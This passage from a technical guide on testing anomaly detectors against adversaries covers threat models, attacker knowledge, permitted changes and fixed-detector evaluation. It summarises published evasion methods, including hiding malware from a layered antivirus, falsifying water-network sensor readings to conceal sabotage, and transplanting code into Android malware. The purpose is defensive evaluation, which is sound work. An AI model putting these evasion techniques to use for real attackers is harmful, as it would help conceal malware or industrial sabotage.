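The attacker's goal can change the result considerably. In the earlier example, five normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, four anomalies score 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and the AUROC is 90%. Suppose the attacker can shift any score by 0.12. Lowering only the anomalies' scores or raising only the normal inputs' scores reduces the AUROC to 80%. Doing both reduces it to 65%.

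Cao and colleagues use a version of PGD that alters both normal inputs and anomalies, so the robust AUROC it gives applies to an attacker who can alter both. A thief with a stolen card controls only the fraudulent payments, so a test that also alters everyone else's payments overstates the harm the thief can do.

The protocol should also specify whether the attacker needs a particular anomaly to pass. A saboteur may need one specific part to get through inspection, while a malware author with a thousand programs can release whichever ones get through. An attack success rate of 5% may be low enough for a factory guarding against sabotage, but it leaves the malware author with 50 usable programs.

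### Attacking the detector or the model behind it

Many detectors protect another model. A hospital might use one to screen sensor readings before a second model predicts a patient's condition. An attacker who wants a wrong prediction then has to deceive the second model without alerting the detector. If $J$ is the error of the protected model, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

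Some studies drop the condition on the right. They look for the perturbation that most increases $J$ and then check whether the detector flags it. This measures how well the detector catches attackers who don't know it is there.

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* that researchers have used "robustness" ambiguously for both kinds of test. They studied post-hoc out-of-distribution detectors, which use a trained image classifier's internal values or outputs to assess whether an input resembles its training data. They attacked only the classifier, then measured how well 16 detectors identified the attacked images. These images were normal before the attack, so the detectors had to pick up the alteration itself, whereas in an ordinary evasion test the input is anomalous from the start.

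One comparison used ImageNet-1K photographs, a ResNet-50 classifier and PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The detector SCALE had an AUROC of 0.20%, so it nearly always ranked attacked images as more normal than unaltered ones. PGD had probably made the classifier very confident in its wrong answers. MDS, which measures distance while accounting for how features vary together, had an AUROC of 99.95%.

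That near-perfect result is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack was not designed to lower the MDS score. Against DeepFool, another attack on the classifier, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, MDS had an AUROC of 49.18%, no better than guessing. Lorenz and colleagues recommend testing every new detector against at least strong attacks on the classifier. They place attacks designed around the detector at the last of four levels of testing, but do not consider them the ultimate goal for this kind of detector.

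The attacker in *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) also makes no attempt to lower the detector's anomaly score. ROAST is a method for choosing which patients' records to use when training a medical anomaly detector. In one experiment, the attacker raises the readings from a diabetic patient's glucose sensor so that a model predicts high blood sugar, which could lead to a dangerous dose of insulin. A detector screens the readings first, but the attacker does not know about it.

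Detectors trained with ROAST caught 71% to 72% of the altered data, averaged over three datasets, four attacks and five kinds of detector, so more than a quarter got through even though the attacker did nothing to hide from the detector. The paper gives separate "black-box" and "white-box" results, but both labels describe what the attacker knows about the prediction model. The attacker knows nothing about the detector in either case.

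Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who took the detector into account could lower its recall, particularly if the detector is differentiable, but they did not test this. Such an attacker can always reuse the original perturbations, so their best attack can't leave recall higher than the original attack did. But to make a reading look normal, the attacker might have to accept a smaller error in the glucose prediction. A full test would therefore count the altered readings that both pass the detector and cause a harmful prediction.

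### Listing what the attacker knows

NIST uses three labels for the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, architecture and any added defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, but may be able to send it inputs. Grey-box covers everything in between, so it can mean that the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, or knows both but has no access to the training data. A protocol is clearer if it states separately whether the attacker knows the architecture, weights, training data and defences.

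| Item | How it helps the attacker |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Building a surrogate of the same kind |
| Weights, or the stored examples of a nearest-neighbour detector | Computing exact scores and any gradients, given the architecture and preprocessing |
| Training data | Training a similar detector; other data from the same distribution may also work |
| Preprocessing | Finding changes that survive rescaling, cropping or feature extraction |
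| Threshold | Knowing when the score is low enough |
| Other layers of defence | Avoiding a second check while deceiving the first |

The threshold often matters less than the other items. In the earlier toy example, PGD lowers an anomaly's score from 1.25 to 1.13, 1.02 and finally 0.97, and the threshold is 1. An attacker who thinks the threshold is 1.05 will stop at 1.02 and get caught, but one who is unsure can use the whole perturbation budget and reach 0.97. Knowing the threshold helps most when extra changes reduce the attacker's gain, as when a thief has to reduce a payment to make it look normal.

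### Four attackers against one malware detector

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, varied the attacker's knowledge while keeping the goal the same. They built a three-layer detector called OBELISK, modelled on commercial antivirus products:

1. The first layer compares a file with 236 signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware, and with a list of known harmless files.
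2. The second layer, the static model, uses decision trees to score the file without running it.
3. The third layer runs the file in an emulator, and a neural network scores its behaviour.

The attacker hides malware by appending bytes to the file or inserting content from harmless programs, which leaves the malware working as before. For each of 700 malicious programs, the attacker tries up to 500 versions on a private model and then submits the result to OBELISK. The four threat models differ in what the attacker has to work with:

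| Threat model | Knows the signatures | Knows the static model | What the attacker practises on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | a public malware model |
| 2 | yes | no | the signatures and the public model |
| 3 | no | yes, but not its thresholds | the static model |
| 4 | yes | yes, but not its thresholds | the signatures and the static model |

An attacker who has the static model guesses its threshold by choosing one that gives a 1% false alarm rate on other data. No attacker knows anything about the emulator layer.

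The attacks were more effective when the attacker knew more. The transfer rate, the share of attacks that evade both the practice model and the full detector, rose from the first threat model to the fourth. Knowing the signatures made a particularly large difference. In the standard version of OBELISK, the signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did, whether or not the attacker also had the static model. Ponte and colleagues think an attacker could realistically obtain the signatures, since antivirus products often store them on users' computers.

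Testing the static model alone would have missed this effect. Another layer can catch an attack that gets past the static model, so a test of one layer may make the whole system look weaker than it is. It may also make the system look stronger, because an attacker can concentrate on the samples that get past every layer.

The attacks were designed to hide malware, but they also slowed OBELISK down. The altered files were larger, and more of them reached the emulator, which takes about 8.1 seconds per file. Ponte and colleagues plan to investigate whether an attacker could exploit this slowdown to overload the system.

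None of the four attackers optimises against the complete detector. At 8.1 seconds per attempt, 500 attempts on each of 700 programs would take almost 33 days if every attempt reached the emulator. An attacker with that much time could do at least as well as these four, so the results give only an upper limit on OBELISK's robustness.

### Scores, alarms and query limits

An attacker who doesn't know a detector's weights can still learn from its responses. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees the model's confidence, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final label. For an anomaly detector, these correspond to seeing the anomaly score and seeing only whether there was an alarm. If a change lowers the score from 1.25 to 1.13, an attacker who sees the score knows that the change helped, while one who sees only alarms notices no difference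 until the score reaches the threshold. Some attackers can't even see alarms, for instance when a factory's alarm goes only to its control room.

Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. How much of an obstacle this is depends on the system. Ahmed and Neamtiu (2024), in *Quantifying the Vulnerability of Anomaly Detection Implementations to Nondeterminism-based Attacks*, cite rate limits suggested by the security company Cloudflare: 20 login requests an hour, or five ordinary queries a second. At those rates, 1,000 login requests would take 50 hours, and 1,000 ordinary queries would take 200 seconds. The protocol should therefore state the number of queries, the rate and the consequences of an alarm. If every alarm blocks an account, an attack that sets off hundreds of alarms needs hundreds of accounts.

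An evaluation should count queries to the deployed detector separately from the attacker's private computing. In the OBELISK study, the attacker made all 500 attempts per program on models the attacker held and sent only the finished files to the deployed detector, so rate limits would have done little to stop the attack.

### An attacker who can only try again

Ahmed and Neamtiu also study an attacker who has no knowledge of the detector and cannot alter the input, but can submit the same anomaly again. This sometimes works because some software gives different results each time it analyses the same data. For example, restarting an isolation forest can produce different random trees and move an anomaly across the threshold.

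They tested four algorithms from three software toolkits on 55 datasets. With scikit-learn's isolation forest at default settings, an average of 4.4% of the anomalies caught in one run passed as normal in the next. If every anomaly had an independent 4.4% chance at each restart, about 90% would get through at least once in 50 restarts. The actual shares were lower, ranging from none on one dataset to 70% on the worst, with 3.9% on the pc1 dataset. Retrying probably helps an attacker mainly with anomalies that already score close to the threshold.

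The defender's choices also affect the risk. Using fewer trees and smaller samples halved the running time but raised the 4.4% to 5.7%, while settings chosen for consistency lowered it to 1.4%. Changing toolkits could raise the risk far more. When Ahmed and Neamtiu moved a one-class support vector machine from scikit-learn to Matlab, the Matlab version classified as normal 83% of the anomalies that the scikit-learn version had caught, even though the settings common to both toolkits were the same.

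These attacks depend on the detector changing between attempts, so they do not work on a frozen detector. An isolation forest that reloads the same saved trees after a restart gives the same input the same score every time. The protocol should state whether the deployed system reloads a saved detector or trains a new one when it restarts. If it trains a new one, the tester needs to repeat the measurement with several random seeds.

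### Full knowledge or a realistic attacker

One argument for assuming the attacker has full knowledge is that secrets leak. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The OBELISK signatures show the danger of relying on secrecy, since they became two-thirds less effective at stopping attacks once the attacker knew them.

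An attacker who knows everything can do whatever a less informed attacker can, so the best full-knowledge attack sets an upper limit on the damage from any attack with the same goal and permitted changes. A test measures this limit only if the tester finds the best attack or comes close to it. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge, is to test a system against worst-case attackers.

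Many attackers never obtain such knowledge or never need it, which is one reason to model attackers more realistically. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. This is only weak evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare, because a successful one might have passed as normal and never been marked as uncertain.

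Full-knowledge tests can also make the wrong detector look more robust. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested AdvDA, a malware detector designed to be updated periodically as malware changes. PGD with full knowledge succeeded 100% of the time. MalGuise, a black-box attack that rewrites parts of a program without changing what it does, succeeded about 13% of the time using only the detector's scores.

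Li and colleagues then retrained AdvDA against each attack. Training against PGD reduced PGD's success rate to as low as 3.2% but gave no protection from MalGuise. Training against MalGuise reduced MalGuise's success rate to 5.1% with little loss of ordinary detection, but left the detector fully vulnerable to PGD. A buyer who relied on the PGD test would choose the detector trained against PGD, the wrong choice if real attackers used something like MalGuise.

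However, the two attacks differ in what they change as well as in what the attacker knows. MalGuise produces working programs, whereas PGD changes the numbers that the detector computes from a program, and no working program may match the altered numbers. The detectors might have ranked differently against a full-knowledge attacker who had to produce working programs. The result therefore supports setting realistic limits on what the attacker can change more than it supports assuming that the attacker knows little.

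If the budget allows, it makes sense to run both full-knowledge and limited-knowledge tests with the same permitted changes. The first estimates the damage if the detector's details leak, and the second estimates the damage while they remain secret. If the budget covers only one, full knowledge is the safer assumption for a detector installed on customers' computers, where attackers can take it apart. Limited knowledge is easier to justify for a detector that runs on the owner's servers and never reveals its scores.

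### A completed protocol

The following form describes Ponte and colleagues' test of the standard version of OBELISK against the attacker in threat model 4.

| Entry | Answer |
|---|---|
| Detector | Signatures, static model and emulator layer, all frozen |
| False-alarm rate | About 1% |
| Goal | Hide malware; no attempt to cause false alarms |
| Target | The detector itself, through its first two layers |
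| Signatures | Known |
| Static model: architecture, weights and preprocessing | Known |
| Static model: training data | Not needed, because the attacker has the trained model |
| Thresholds | Unknown; the attacker aims for 1% false alarms on other data |
| Emulator layer | Unknown |
| Feedback from the deployed detector | None used to improve the attack |
| Private computing | Up to 500 attempts per program for each attack, on the attacker's own copy |
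| Retries | At least three altered versions of each program; one success is enough |
| Permitted changes | Extra bytes or content from harmless programs; the malware must still work |
| Test inputs | 700 malicious programs, 100 from each of seven families |
| Main result | Share of programs for which the detector catches every altered version |
| Not tested | Attacks on the emulator layer, attacks optimised against the full detector, poisoning |

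## Stating which changes the attacker may make

For photographs, a norm and a limit on its size often describe the permitted changes well enough, for example an L-infinity budget of 8/255. All the colour values share the same unit and range. An attacker who holds the image file can change each value independently, and the picture still shows the same thing as long as every change is small.

These conditions rarely hold for tables, network records or sensor readings. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". This is the smallest possible change under the L0 norm, which counts altered entries, but a bank would be right to treat the applicant differently.

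Mixed units can also distort distance limits. *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (Silva, 2025) presents AURORA, a tool for testing models on tabular data. It gives less weight to successful attacks that move an input further than a set distance. For one classifier of network traffic, a single feature with very large values raised this distance to 1,277,308, so even attacks that had produced impossible values kept their full weight. For a second classifier with rescaled features, the distance was 12.08. Rescaling makes the units comparable, but the tester still has to find out which values the attacker can change and which combinations can occur.

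### Four sensors and one anomaly

A small example shows how much these limits matter. A detector reads four standardised sensors, so 0 is a sensor's normal average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The anomaly score is the Euclidean length of the four readings, and a score above 3 raises an alarm. Sensor 1 measures tank pressure. Sabotage has produced the readings (4, 2, 0, 0), which have a score of √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.47.

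The attacker looks for the nearest readings that pass. If $C$ is the set of readings the attacker can produce, the smallest evading change is

$$r = \min_{x' \in C} \|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(x') \le 3$$

If nothing in $C$ passes, evasion is impossible whatever the budget.

Suppose first that the attacker can change all four sensor readings. The smallest change that reduces the length to 3 moves the readings straight towards the origin, so the attacker multiplies each one by 3/4.47 and gets (2.68, 1.34, 0, 0). This change has a length of 4.47 − 3 = 1.47.

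An attacker who can change only sensor 1 has to leave sensor 2 at 2. The new reading $x_1$ must satisfy $x_1^2 + 2^2 \le 9$, so it can be at most √5 ≈ 2.24, and the smallest change that evades the detector is 4 − 2.24 ≈ 1.76. An attacker who can change only sensor 2 can't evade the detector, because sensor 1 stays at 4, which keeps the length at 4 or more, above the limit of 3.

Suppose the attacker can again write all four sensors, but the sabotage harms the tank only if sensor 1 stays at 2.8 or above. The first solution lowered sensor 1 to 2.68, so it would no longer harm the tank. The smallest change that causes harm without raising the alarm sets sensor 1 to 2.8 and sensor 2 to √(9 − 2.8²) = 1.08, and its size is √(1.20² + 0.92²) = 1.51. If harm requires sensor 1 to be at least 3.2, the length is also at least 3.2, so every harmful reading raises the alarm.

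| Limits on the attacker | Nearest evading readings | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors writable | (2.68, 1.34, 0, 0) | 1.47 |
| Only sensor 1 writable | (2.24, 2, 0, 0) | 1.76 |
| Only sensor 2 writable | none | evasion impossible |
| All writable, sensor 1 at least 2.8 | (2.80, 1.08, 0, 0) | 1.51 |
| All writable, sensor 1 at least 3.2 | none | evasion impossible |

At an L2 budget of 1.5, only the first of these attackers succeeds, although the detector, the anomaly and the budget are the same in every row. A robustness figure therefore applies only to a particular detector under a particular threat model. An attacker who can change only sensor 1 and must keep it at 2.8 or above can't get the length below √(2.8² + 2²) = 3.44, so the two limits together prevent evasion, even though either alone would allow it.

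### Which readings the attacker can write

A water network's sensors may be connected to controllers that are kilometres apart, so an attacker who breaks into one controller reaches only part of the data. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) measured what such an attacker can achieve against trained autoencoder detectors. They used data from BATADAL, a simulated water distribution network with 43 sensors, and from 82 of the sensors in WADI, a physical water distribution testbed. In both, an attack has already disturbed the physical process, and the attacker tries to hide it by falsifying readings on their way to the detector.

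They compared three methods:

- Replay sends normal readings recorded at the same time of day some days earlier.
- The iterative attack uses full knowledge of the detector. It picks the reading that the autoencoder reconstructs worst, tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps the best one and repeats.
- The learned attack does not need the detector's internals. The attacker trains a separate autoencoder on normal readings and sends its reconstructions in place of the true readings.

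The table gives the detector's recall over the anomalous time steps. Without any concealment, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

| Sensors the attacker can write | Replay | Iterative | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL: all 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL: 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL: 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| BATADAL: one controller's sensors | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI: all 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
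| WADI: 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI: 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI: one controller's sensors | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replay works very well when the attacker controls every sensor. With 25 of the 43 BATADAL sensors it backfires, because the replayed readings contradict the true ones and the autoencoder has learned how the readings vary together. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails unless the attacker controls about 95% of the sensors. Their figures are more mixed, since replaying just four WADI sensors still lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.44. But a tester who tried only replay with 25 BATADAL sensors would have wrongly concluded that partial access is harmless, because the iterative attack with 25 sensors lowered recall to 0.16.

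Altering the readings of four of the 82 sensors was enough to lower recall on WADI to 0.12. These detectors average the squared reconstruction errors over all the sensors, so a few badly reconstructed readings can dominate the score, and correcting those few is probably enough to hide the anomaly. For each disturbance, Erba and colleagues picked the sensors that an unrestricted attack had altered most often, which assumes that the attacker happens to control the best ones. An attacker who takes over a single controller is more realistic, and on WADI the iterative attack did just as well in that case.

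The protocol should state which sensors the attacker can read as well as which it can write. The single-controller figures for the learned attack assume that the attacker can read every sensor but write only those on the captured controller. When reading was also limited to that controller, recall recovered slightly, from 0.34 to 0.39 on BATADAL and from 0.36 to 0.45 on WADI.

### Values, relations and timing

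Even when an attacker may change a feature, only some values are allowed. An age has to be a whole number in a plausible range, and a category has to come from a fixed list. Relations between features restrict the attacker further. Dyrmishi and colleagues mention a table in which the total debt must equal the mortgage debt plus the credit card debt, so an attacker who changes one entry has to change another to match.

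*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both kinds of limit with a detector of phishing pages. One feature records whether a page uses a certain email function, so it can be 0 or 1 but not 0.5. Two others record the percentage of links that are empty and the percentage that lead to other sites. If 100% of the links are empty, the 2nd percentage can't be 20%. Basic PGD readily violates these limits because it treats every feature as a continuous number that can change independently of the others.

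The learned attack on the water systems had a similar problem, since a neural network produces continuous outputs but a pump is either on or off. Erba and colleagues rounded these outputs to the nearest permitted state and then had to make other readings consistent, for example by setting a pump's speed to zero when the pump was off.

When the detector scores a live stream, the attacker has to replace each reading before the next one arrives and can't use later readings. WADI reports once a second. The iterative attack took 0.60 seconds per time step on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds, so it probably took more than a second on some steps. The learned attack took about 5 milliseconds. In a live trial on the testbed, where readings arrived every ten seconds, the detector caught four of five disturbances when they weren't concealed and none when either attack concealed them.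 The trial shows that both methods are fast enough for that testbed, but it doesn't test partial access because the attacker could alter every reading.

The protocol should also specify when concealment begins. The WADI detector bases each decision on its average reconstruction error over the last 60 seconds, so an attacker who starts concealing the attack late can't undo the errors already in that window.

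### The altered input must still do the harm

An attacker who falsifies sensor readings can change them without reducing the damage, because the damage happens in the pipes. In the four-sensor example, this attacker can report any pressure and ignore the requirement that sensor 1 stay at 2.8. The requirement applies to an attacker who can't falsify readings and has to run the tank itself at a pressure the detector will accept. It can also apply when the harm comes from someone acting on the reading. In the ROAST experiment, for instance, the falsified glucose readings still had to register as high in the prediction model.

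Malware carries its harm inside the input. The detector scores features that it computes from the program, such as the permissions an app requests, and an attacker has to change the program to change the features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of feature values the feature space. If $\varphi$ computes the features of a program $z$ and the attacker transforms the program into $T(z)$, then

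$$\varphi(T(z)) = \varphi(z) + \delta + \eta$$

Here $\delta$ is the feature change the attacker wanted, and $\eta$ contains the side effects. For instance, adding a function call may also require adding code that prepares its inputs, and that code has its own features. These side effects can raise or lower the score. The attacker usually can't avoid them by choosing ideal feature values and then building a program to match, because there may be no program with exactly those values.

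Pierazzi and colleagues argue that every problem-space attack should have four explicit limits. The table lists the limits they set for their own attack, which hides Android malware by transplanting code from harmless apps into it.

| What to state | Their Android attack |
|---|---|
| Available changes | Adding code from harmless apps; removing nothing |
| What the altered object must still do | Behave exactly as before, which it does because the added code never runs |
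| Plausibility to a human inspector | Realistic code; each transplanted piece adds at most one permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous |
| Preprocessing the attack must survive | Program analysis that strips out unused code |

The attacker had full knowledge of the two target classifiers, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN is a linear model of app features. Sec-SVM is a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. Before the attack, DREBIN caught 5,330 malicious apps and Sec-SVM caught 4,108. The attack produced an evading version of every one of these apps except those on which the transplanting software crashed, in most cases in under 100 seconds.

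Sec-SVM forced the attack to change more features, but the extra ones took the attacker very little effort because a single piece of transplanted code can add many features. Sec-SVM therefore looks more robust than it is if the tester measures effort with a norm. An earlier attack on Android detectors had capped the change at 20 features, while evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 on average. A tester using that cap would probably have concluded that Sec-SVM was robust. Both targets are supervised classifiers, but the same mistake is possible with any detector that scores features computed from a program.

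Feature-space tests are still useful for ruling out attacks. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evading program can exist only if some permitted change to the features also evades the detector. If a tester could show that no such change exists, the detector would be safe from real programs too. But finding such a change guarantees that an evading program exists only if the attacker can make every permitted feature change, as someone editing pixels can.

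The most direct check is to build the altered object and see whether it still works. When that is impractical, a tester can use a second model to judge whether the altered input is still anomalous. Ben-Tov and colleagues did the direct check on 11 real phishing pages. They computed altered features, then edited the pages' addresses and code by hand to match. This produced pages that evaded the detector in about 55% of cases.

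### Limits that are too loose or too strict

Each added limit removes readings from the set $C$, so the smallest evading change either grows or stays the same. A tester who ignores a real limit therefore understates robustness. In the four-sensor example, an attacker who can write only sensor 2 cannot evade the detector, but a tester who ignored that limit would report that a change of 1.47 defeats it. A tester who assumes a limit that the attacker does not face overstates robustness.

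Silva shows how large an effect requiring valid data can have. The experiment used 100 records of network traffic, divided equally between normal traffic and three kinds of attack. The two targets were a neural network and CatBoost, a model built from decision trees. The table gives the percentage of records whose predicted label changed. A dash marks a combination Silva did not test.

| Method | Trees, any values | Trees, valid values | Network, any values | Network, valid values |
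|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 73 | 9 | 81 | 0 |
| HopSkipJump | 76 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | – | – | 13 | 2 |
| A2PM | – | 1 | – | 11 |

The first three methods come from work on images and don't check whether table entries are valid. Silva concludes that they exaggerate the danger, and the drop from 100% to 0% suggests that most of their successes relied on impossible records. The percentages also include harmless traffic mislabelled as an attack. When HopSkipJump was used specifically to make malicious records pass as normal, it succeeded against the trees only 4% of the time, even with invalid values allowed.

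But the low figures for valid records may be due as much to the attacks as to the models. Silva repaired the records after the attack had finished to make them valid, converting categories to permitted values and, for the trees, rounding whole-number features. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump look for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past the decision boundary, and a repair can easily push the record back across it.

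The four-sensor example has the same problem if sensor 1 can report only whole numbers. Rounding the best unrestricted solution, (2.68, 1.34, 0, 0), gives (3, 1.34, 0, 0), which has a length of 3.29 and raises the alarm. A tester who stopped there would wrongly call the detector robust, because the readings (2, 2, 0, 0) are also valid and have a length of only 2.83. A search restricted to valid readings finds this solution, though it requires a larger change of 2.

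Something similar happened with the neural network. A2PM is an attack designed for tables, so it keeps to permitted patterns of values while it searches. It changed the network's label for 11 records, whereas the repaired HopSkipJump records changed none, so the network's true failure rate can't be zero.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found a comparable gap on a dataset of phishing pages. An earlier study required attacks to obey rules extracted automatically from the data. Its best attack succeeded 60% of the time, and the study concluded that such rules make models more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the same kind of rules, and their attack for tabular data both obeyed them and fooled the model 87.6% of the time. Even ordinary PGD reached 67.1% after they tuned it.

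Rules extracted from data are unreliable. Ben-Tov and colleagues checked their preferred set of 5,000 rules on records from a bank's marketing campaign. The rules rejected 75.1% of records deliberately made impossible and accepted 88.3% of genuine ones. A test based on these rules would let an attacker use about a quarter of the impossible records and forbid about one in eight of the genuine ones.

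A tester can check each limit by asking what enforces it, which may be physics, a file format, a check elsewhere in the system, or the attacker's own need to cause harm. A pattern that normal data usually follow doesn't count as a limit, because the detector is meant to flag departures from it. Suppose sensor 2 normally reads half of sensor 1, as in (4, 2, 0, 0). A tester who forbids any other ratio will conclude that an attacker with access only to sensor 1 can't change anything. But if the plant doesn't check the ratio, that attacker can send (2.24, 2, 0, 0) and evade the detector with a change of 1.76.

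A limit can also be reasonable for one attacker and wrong for another. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android malware detector that none of the five attack families tested could evade. MalSets turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. It then computes a score that can't fall when any of those values rises, so adding harmless features never lowers the score. For this anomaly, the four-sensor detector's score can't fall either if the attacker can only raise readings, because every increase makes the length greater.

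All five families of attack only add material to the app. Herzog and colleagues say that removing or disguising features is feasible but leave it out of scope. Restricting a test to additions makes sense if deleting parts of the malware would break it. An attacker who can rewrite the malware and remove its most incriminating features may be able to lower the score, and the result doesn't measure how often that would work. When a tester can't establish whether such a limit holds, running the test with and without it shows how much the result depends on it.

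## Running attacks on a detector that stays fixed

Once a tester has written the threat model, the measurement runs in this order:

1. Save the detector and record its version.
2. Reproduce its performance on unaltered inputs.
3. Test it on random noise and on natural changes, such as different lighting or a drifting sensor.
4. Attack inputs that played no part in its training, and score the results with the saved detector.

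### Saving the detector and reproducing its clean results

The saved copy has to include everything that turns a raw input into a decision. The record should also list the software library versions, because a new release may resize images or round numbers slightly differently. A file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, makes it easy to check later that the file hasn't changed.

A detector can also change while it is running. Many neural networks use batch normalization, which rescales their internal values using running averages. In training mode, the network updates these averages every time it processes data, even if its weights are fixed, so a 1,000-step attack could alter the detector 1,000 times. The tester should switch the network to evaluation mode and check that the same few hundred inputs get the same scores before and after the attack.

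The tester checks the clean results first because a faulty set-up can look like a successful attack. If the tester feeds in images with the red and blue channels swapped, for instance, the detector may do badly even without an attack. Old code makes such faults more likely. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) found that most recent detectors had no public code and that much of the public code was outdated. They had to move three detectors to newer software before they could attack them.

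An exact saved copy of a detector should give the same scores as the original apart from rounding, but a copy rebuilt from a published description may differ by chance. Khan and Krawczyk built each of their nearest-neighbour detectors with three random seeds. On VisA, a benchmark with 12 categories of industrial images, the clean AUROC had a standard deviation of 1.8 points when the detector stored one normal image and 0.1 points when it stored eight. A two-point gap could therefore easily be chance with one stored image, but probably indicates a mistake with eight.

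### Noise, drift and changes in lighting

The four-sensor detector from the previous section shows that a detector can pass a noise test and still fail under attack. It raises an alarm when the Euclidean length of the readings exceeds 3, and the anomaly is at (4, 2, 0, 0). Suppose noise moves every reading up or down by 1.2. Of the 16 sign combinations, those with the shortest length give (2.8, 0.8, ±1.2, ±1.2). Their length is 3.37, so the detector always catches the anomaly. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 1.2 can lower the first two readings by 1.2 and leave the others alone. This gives (2.8, 0.8, 0, 0), which has a length of 2.91, so the detector raises no alarm.

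Drift can instead cause false alarms. If every sensor starts to read 1.2 too high, the detector still catches the anomaly, but normal readings of (1, 0, 0, 0) become (2.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2). Their length is 3.03, so they set off an alarm. Natural changes often have this effect because they make inputs look less like the training data, which raises their scores. An attacker hiding an anomaly needs to lower its score, and a detector that copes well with drift may not prevent that.

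*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 8,000 photographs for eight inspection tasks, some of them taken under changed lighting. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on these data. Entrants trained only on normal images and had to mark the defective pixels in each test image. The table gives pixel-level F1-scores, as percentages, for two of the entries and three older detectors on two test sets, one with the same lighting as the training images and one with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar lighting.

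| Detector | Familiar lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |
| SuperAD (competition entry) | 47.8 | 43.2 | 10% |
| ISVL (competition winner) | 53.8 | 51.4 | 4% |

PatchCore's small relative loss is weak evidence of robustness, because it already located hardly any of the defects correctly before the attack. SuperAD's result is more impressive because it kept about 90% of its score despite having no training stage of its own, only a memory bank of features from normal images.

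A test set that mixes lighting conditions can hide the effect of one of them. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports results separately for each lighting condition for two versions of the detector INP-Former. On underexposed images, image-level AUROC fell by 6.7 points for one version and 2.5 for the other, while on overexposed images both lost less than 0.3 points.

Changes in background are worth testing as well as changes in lighting. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaces the plain backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures. This lowered the performance of popular detectors by 1.7 to 16 points and sometimes changed their ranking. Edited images are easy to produce, but Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer (2025) argue in *Robust AD* that artificial changes often miss the complexity of real ones. They instead photographed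 objects under controlled changes of lighting, position and background.

None of these tests looks for the most harmful change, so good results are weak evidence that the detector would withstand an attacker. A lighting change can alter most pixels by far more than eight levels without lowering the score of a single defect. The tests are still useful alongside an attack, because comparing the attack with random noise of the same budget shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice of direction. If a natural change that the attacker could imitate already defeats the detector, no more sophisticated attack is needed.

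### Following the gradient of a reconstruction error

With an autoencoder, the tester can run PGD directly on the score. Write $\hat x = D(E(x))$ for the reconstruction and $J$ for the matrix of its derivatives, which records how each number in $\hat x$ responds to each number in $x$. The gradient of the score is then

$$\nabla_x \|x - \hat x\|^2 = 2\,(I - J)^\top (x - \hat x)$$

An attacker can lower the error by moving the input towards its reconstruction, or by changing the input so that the network reconstructs more of the anomaly. The $J$ in the formula accounts for the second method. Code that treats the reconstruction as a constant leaves $J$ out, which may make the attack much weaker.

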